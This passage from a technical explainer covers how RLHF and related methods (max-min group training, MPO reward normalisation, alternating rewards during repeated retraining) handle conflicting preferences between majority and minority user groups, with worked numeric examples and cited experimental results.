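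Setting β = 1 fixes this only if the starting model writes both answers equally often. If it omits the grant nine times out of ten, a reward margin of ln 4 raises the odds of omitting it from 9:1 to 36:1. The assistant then explains the grant only 2.7% of the time, although 20% of people prefer that answer and the reward model represents their share exactly.

One remedy is to replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a reward for keeping the policy's answers varied. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(βr) alone, which restores odds of 4 to 1 at β = 1. This works for a choice between two answers, but with free text the starting model's probabilities also keep the policy from producing nonsense, so a developer can't simply discard them.

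If a conditional reward model receives the user's position, the policy must receive it too. Otherwise, the policy has to give every user the same mixture of answers. Training then optimises the average reward over users, and the conflict disappears at this last stage.

### Training for the worst-off group

When the policy has no information about who is asking, a developer can still choose a different compromise. Chakraborty and colleagues train the policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward and updates the policy to raise the lowest. Group size doesn't matter, so a group with 20% of users gets the same protection as one with 80%.

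In the film-review experiment, this max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short, whereas the single-score assistant had ignored brevity. The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, preferred the trained assistant's answers to the original model's. Each cell gives the first group's percentage, then the second's. The second group is the minority at 10:1.

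| Groups | Max-min | Single score, 1:1 data | Single score, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild's level / PhD level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / thorough | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the single score trained on 10:1 data, without lowering the majority's. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe finding the groups only in data where they were equally large, so the single score trained on 1:1 data is the fairer comparison. Compared with that score, max-min training raised the same minority group's win rate by 8, 2 and 3 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so this advantage remains uncertain.

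Both groups could gain at once because each answer was compared with the original model's. An answer can improve on the original by both groups' standards without being either group's ideal. Both groups can't gain when the choice is between only two answers and they rank them in opposite order.

Max-min training also depends on where each group's reward scale has its zero. It compares the groups' average rewards, which requires a common zero, but votes can't determine one because adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its margins unchanged. Suppose the reward model for poorer students scores explaining the grant 10 points above omitting it, and the model for richer students scores explaining it 1 point below. Suppose also that the starting policy is equally likely to do either, and β = 1. If both models give omission a score of zero, the richer students never have the higher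 average, so training uses only their scores and the assistant explains the grant 27% of the time. If both give explanation a score of zero, the poorer students never have the higher average, so training uses only their scores and the assistant explains the grant nearly every time.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, identify this problem and put the rewards on a common scale first. For each prompt, they subtract a constant from each group's rewards:

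normalised reward = r − (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers)

In the example, both choices of zero now give the same result, and the assistant explains the grant 88% of the time. The poorer students still have more influence because their margin is larger, although a larger margin doesn't necessarily mean that a group has more at stake.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the best max-min policy has a simple form. If π_k is the policy trained for group k alone, then

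π(answer) is proportional to π₁(answer)^λ₁ × π₂(answer)^λ₂ × …

where the λs are positive and add up to 1. A developer can therefore train one policy per group and search for the right λs, with no further reinforcement learning. In the example, the poorer students' policy gets a weight of 0.27. Wang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of max-min training at much lower computing cost. The formula needs probabilities from every group's policy, however, so the result is several models in one container unless the developer distils them into one.

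### Alternating between rewards

Another way to keep a policy from narrowing is to select outputs using one group's reward at a time. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studied this for models retrained repeatedly on their own best outputs. In each selection, the model writes many candidates, a random draw picks reward 1 with probability q or reward 2 otherwise, and the chosen reward selects a winner by the Bradley–Terry rule. The model then trains on the winners.

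With many candidates and perfect retraining, each round changes the probability of an answer x to

new p(x) = p(x) × [q × e^(r₁(x)) / Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^(r₂(x)) / Z₂]

Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the model's current answers. They keep the system in balance because Z₁ rises as answers that score high on reward 1 become common, so each of those answers gains less. Meanwhile, answers that score high on reward 2 become rare, which lowers Z₂ and makes each of them gain more.

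Falahati and colleagues prove that, if each reward scores its own kind of answer clearly higher than the other kind, the model keeps producing both kinds, in proportions that approach q and 1 − q as the rewards become more sharply opposed. This limit is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises a weighted product of the two sides' gains, each measured from what that side would get if the model produced only the other's answers.

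Whether the minority's answer survives depends on whether the developer averages the rewards before selecting or alternates between them. In the running example, the margins are +2 and −2 and the shares are 80% and 20%. If the developer averages first, A has a margin of 1.2, so its odds grow by a factor of 3.3 every round and B vanishes. If the rewards alternate, solving the update for two answers gives a stable mixture of 89% A and 11% B. B ends up below the minority's 20% share because it sometimes loses even when the minority's reward is used to select.

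Alternation can still eliminate a small minority's answer, and it protects mild disagreements less well than sharp ones. In this two-answer case, B survives only if the minority's share exceeds the probability that the majority's own reward model assigns to B. That threshold is 12% with margins of 2 and 38% with margins of 0.5, so a 20% minority keeps its answer in the first case but loses it entirely in the second.

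In experiments with GPT-2, two rewards with equal influence favoured answers of different lengths. The further apart the target lengths were, the more varied the model's answer lengths remained, as the theory predicts. Unequal influence sharply reduced variety in a test with images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each reward favoured one class, and the researchers measured variety by entropy, which is 0 when every picture belongs to one class and 0.69 when two classes are equally common. Entropy was 1.10 when the rewards had equal influence, 0.79 at 60/40, 0.04 at 70/30, 0.11 at 80/20 and 0.01 at 90/10. A lasting 70/30 mixture of two classes would have had an entropy of 0.61, so almost no variety remained in the final images when the weaker reward had 30% of the influence or less. This could be because the rewards were too weakly opposed, or because variety was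 lost by chance, since each round kept only 2,500 of 50,000 generated images.
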